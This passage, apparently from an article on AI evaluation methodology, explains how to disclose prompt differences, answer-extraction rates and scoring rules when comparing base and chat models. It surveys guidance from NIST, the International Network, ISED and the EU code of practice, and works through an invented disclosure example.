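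The criteria also cover answer extractors only briefly. When a model grades answers, McCaslin and colleagues ask for its name, its instructions and its agreement with human graders, but only for tests that are not multiple choice. For multiple-choice tests, the report must explain scoring details that readers would not expect and that could affect the results. An extractor that misses 40% of a base model's answers certainly qualifies, but an evaluator has to notice the problem before reporting it.

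### Guidance from governments and conferences

The newest guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Published in July, it is non-binding advice for outside evaluators. It advises that scoring "should always be comparable", with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities.

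This distinction is sensible, but using one extractor for all models does not guarantee comparable scoring. In Lyu's ARC-Challenge example, the same box-only extractor scored both models, yet most of the measured gain came from format. The guidance also calls for checking automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which offers some protection. When a base model is compared with a chat model, that sample needs enough responses from each.

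Under the guidance, evaluators who adjust a prompt should also record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A full record would show that only the base model had been given examples, although the guidance has no separate item for this. As a rule of thumb to start from, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score, and at 60% accuracy the standard error rises from 2.2 points to between 4.0 and 4.9. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a base model's answers are readable needs far fewer questions for the pilot.

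This guidance does not cover automated refusal testing or tests of how models tend to behave, so it does not directly help researchers who compare base and chat models on sycophancy or refusals.

The International Network builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, for voluntary use on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft lists comparability across models among its principles and advises evaluators to make qualified claims. A paper that attributes a lead to post-training when the prompts also differed would go against that advice, even if it disclosed the prompts.

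*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED), makes similar proposals and is also only advice. The minimum it recommends includes the method, the limitations and the model's settings, including the version, the temperature and any system or user prompts. Reporting these for every model in a comparison would show that the prompts differed, but the post doesn't call for an explicit statement of the difference.

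The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A study has internal validity if its design rules out other explanations for the result. A study that attributes a difference between a base model and a chat model to post-training lacks internal validity if the two models received different prompts, because the prompts could also explain the difference. On this reading, a company that made such a claim would not satisfy the code just by disclosing the prompts, although the requirement is general and does not single out prompts.

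Machine learning conferences can also make their rules a condition of submission. The best-known checklist dates from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. McCaslin and colleagues write that many conferences have adopted such standards, which require authors to describe their models, datasets, code and experimental procedures clearly. Authors could probably meet such a general requirement by printing the two models' prompts in an appendix, even if the passage comparing the models doesn't mention that the prompts differ.

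OLMES, the proposed standard from 2024, is voluntary too, but it sets out how to run a test rather than what to report. It fixes details such as the prompt layout, the solved examples and the adjustment for long answers. A paper that follows such a standard need only name it and list any departures, including those that apply to just some of the models.

### What published releases leave out

Lyu examined 18 recent releases of reasoning models and models trained with RLVR to see how developers had produced multiple-choice scores outside the training domain. Five releases had no such scores. Four of the other 13 used different methods for different benchmarks or models, so Lyu counted 17 results. Thirteen results came from answers extracted from generated text and one came from likelihoods. For the remaining three, neither the paper nor any public code showed the method. Lyu did not choose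 the releases by a fixed rule, so these numbers are not estimates for the whole field.

The count probably makes reporting look better than it is. Lyu classed a result as read from generated text if, for example, the release stated a sampling temperature, which a release can do without naming its extractor. SimpleRL-Zoo is in this group, yet its repository has neither the questions nor a script for its MMLU scores, and the paper doesn't describe how the models' answers were sampled for those scores.

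Xiaomi's release of its reasoning model MiMo-7B shows why this matters for base models. Xiaomi scored the version trained with reinforcement learning on the text it generated, but Lyu could not find out how Xiaomi scored the base model. Both versions have scores for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, but readers who compare those scores can't tell whether the two models were tested in the same way.

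### Twelve things to report

A report that compares base and chat models should contain at least the following. Some of the reasons come from Lyu's data.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, as the string each model received | "We asked for a boxed answer" fits many prompts. For one pair of models on MMLU, two prompts that both asked for a box gave format shares of 88% and 31%. |
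| The number, source and order of solved examples | The examples may favour one answer letter, or come from the test itself. |
| The chat template, any system message and the place of the examples | "Each model's own template" can mean two different inputs. Open-Reasoner-Zero's trained model has a different template from its base model. |
| The sampling settings | Random sampling may harm a base model's responses more than a chat model's. |
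| The length limit | With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the limit on 98.7% of questions. |
| The extractor, its version and how the evaluator ran it | On the same outputs, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor reported a gain of 1.0 point with its last step, a search for a letter in the text, and 12.8 points without it. |
| The extraction rate for each model | It limits how many points each model can have lost to unread answers. |
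| The treatment of unread answers | The invented base model scores 45% if they count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator drops them. |
| The models that departed from the common protocol | Otherwise the reader has to compare the settings model by model. |
| When and why the evaluator decided on the departure | An evaluator who has seen the results has more opportunity to favour one model. |
| A rerun of all models under a common protocol, or the reason there is none | Without it, nobody can tell whether the gap depends on the departure. |
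| The individual outputs | Other people can then score them again. |

For tests of behaviour, the report should also say how the prompt describes the assistant and what the assistant does in each example. If a language model judges the replies, the report should give the judge's agreement with human readers separately for base and chat models, since base models' replies are often harder to judge.

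Three of the items correspond to Lyu's recommendations, none of which requires retraining a model. Lyu asks evaluators to name the extractor used for each score, report its extraction rate on the base model, and score the same outputs with a second extractor that can parse both models' answers.

An evaluator can measure the base model's rate before a trained version exists, and that rate can reveal a problem immediately. On the three multiple-choice tests, the four extractors found an option letter in 5.7%, 31.4%, 39.3% and 91.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses. A report should give the rate for every model, not just the base model, because in Lyu's trial with Llama-3.1-8B the trained model's answers became harder to extract.

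A report should also define what counts as an extracted answer. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate with the MATH extractor is 21.6% if an empty box counts and 0.0% if it doesn't. When Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor finds no box, it returns the whole response and the scoring uses the first character, so a response that began "Anna ran 100 metres" would count as the answer A.

Scoring the responses with a second extractor shows how much of a gain depends on the first one, but both may miss the same answers. It also helps to read a random sample of each model's unread responses to estimate roughly how many contain the right answer.

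### Releasing the outputs

When the outputs are public, anyone can apply a different extractor to them, including one developed after the paper appeared. Chandak and colleagues also asked researchers to release their outputs. Doing so saves other researchers a lot of computing time, since Lyu's main set of outputs took about 30 hours to generate on graphics processors, while the scoring runs on a laptop.

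Of Lyu's 264 output files, 256 were too large to publish with the paper and are available only on request. Lyu published a hash of every file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who obtains a file can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published.

Some outputs should not be public. Responses to harmful requests may contain usable instructions, and outputs that repeat questions from a private test can end up in the training data of later models. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material and describe how they made and checked it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

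Released outputs can't replace a rerun under a common protocol, because they contain only what each model wrote in response to its own prompt.

### A disclosure for the invented example

Suppose that a paper compares the invented base and chat models on 1,000 questions and describes the test like this:

> We evaluated each model with a suitable prompt. Post-training improves accuracy from 71.8% to 74.5%.

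Both scores are correct, and "a suitable prompt" even hints at a difference. But readers can't tell which model had examples, and the second sentence credits the whole lead to post-training. A better version would be:

> We tested the two models with different prompts. The base model received five solved examples before each question, and the chat model received none. We drew the examples at random from the benchmark's training set and used the same five throughout. We added them after a pilot on 50 separate questions, in which our extractor read 30 of the base model's answers and 49 of the chat model's. We decided this before marking the pilot answers. In the main test, the same extractor (version 1.2) read 97% of the base model's answers and 98% of the chat model's. We counted unread answers as wrong. We also ran both models with the same number of examples. With none, the chat model led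 by 29.5 points (74.5% against 45.0%), but the extractor read only 60% of the base model's answers. With five, the chat model trailed by 1.8 points (70.0% against 71.8%). Each gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. The chat model used its chat template in every run, and the base model received plain text. Our results do not show that post-training improved accuracy on this benchmark. Appendix B contains the prompts, settings and extractor code, and we have released all 4,000 responses.

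The results table needs a shorter note of its own:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Base model* | 71.8% | 97% |
| Chat model | 74.5% | 98% |

> *The base model's prompt included five solved examples, and the chat model's included none. The chat model scores 29.5 points higher than the base model when neither prompt includes examples, and 1.8 points lower when both include five.

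The first sentence of the disclosure keeps readers from assuming that both models took the same test. The number and source of the examples let readers find them in the appendix, check that none is a test question and see whether they favour one answer.

The pilot figures show that the base model's answers were hard to read and that the problem was known before the main test. Readers still have to trust the claim that nobody had marked the pilot answers. A plan filed before the main test would support that claim, and the International Network considers such preregistration best practice.

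The disclosure includes the extraction rates and the scoring rule for unread answers, so a reader can calculate each model's range of possible scores, which is 71.8% to 74.8% for the base model and 74.5% to 76.5% for the chat model. The ranges overlap slightly, so unread answers alone could in principle account for the chat model's 2.7-point lead.

The reruns with equal numbers of examples show that the models' ranking depends on the prompt. The margin of error shows that only the 29.5-point gap is clearly larger than chance, and the 60% extraction rate may explain why it is so large. Readers learn from the sentence about the template that one difference remains even in these reruns. They can use the released responses to test the extractor themselves.

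### Where the disclosure belongs

The note should go directly under the table, because many people will see the scores without reading the methods section. The fuller paragraph belongs in the main text, with the model comparison. If the abstract mentions the 2.7-point lead, it should also mention that only the base model had examples. Prompts, code and the record of earlier attempts can go in an appendix.

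The appendix should be part of the same document. Under STREAM, information that appears only in another document, even the paper that introduced the benchmark, doesn't count towards a report's score. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that nothing important gets lost. Two studies of base models already come close to this. The report on 801-30B-A3B lists its protocols in a table, and Trott and colleagues published their chat-format retest alongside the results from the shared prompt.
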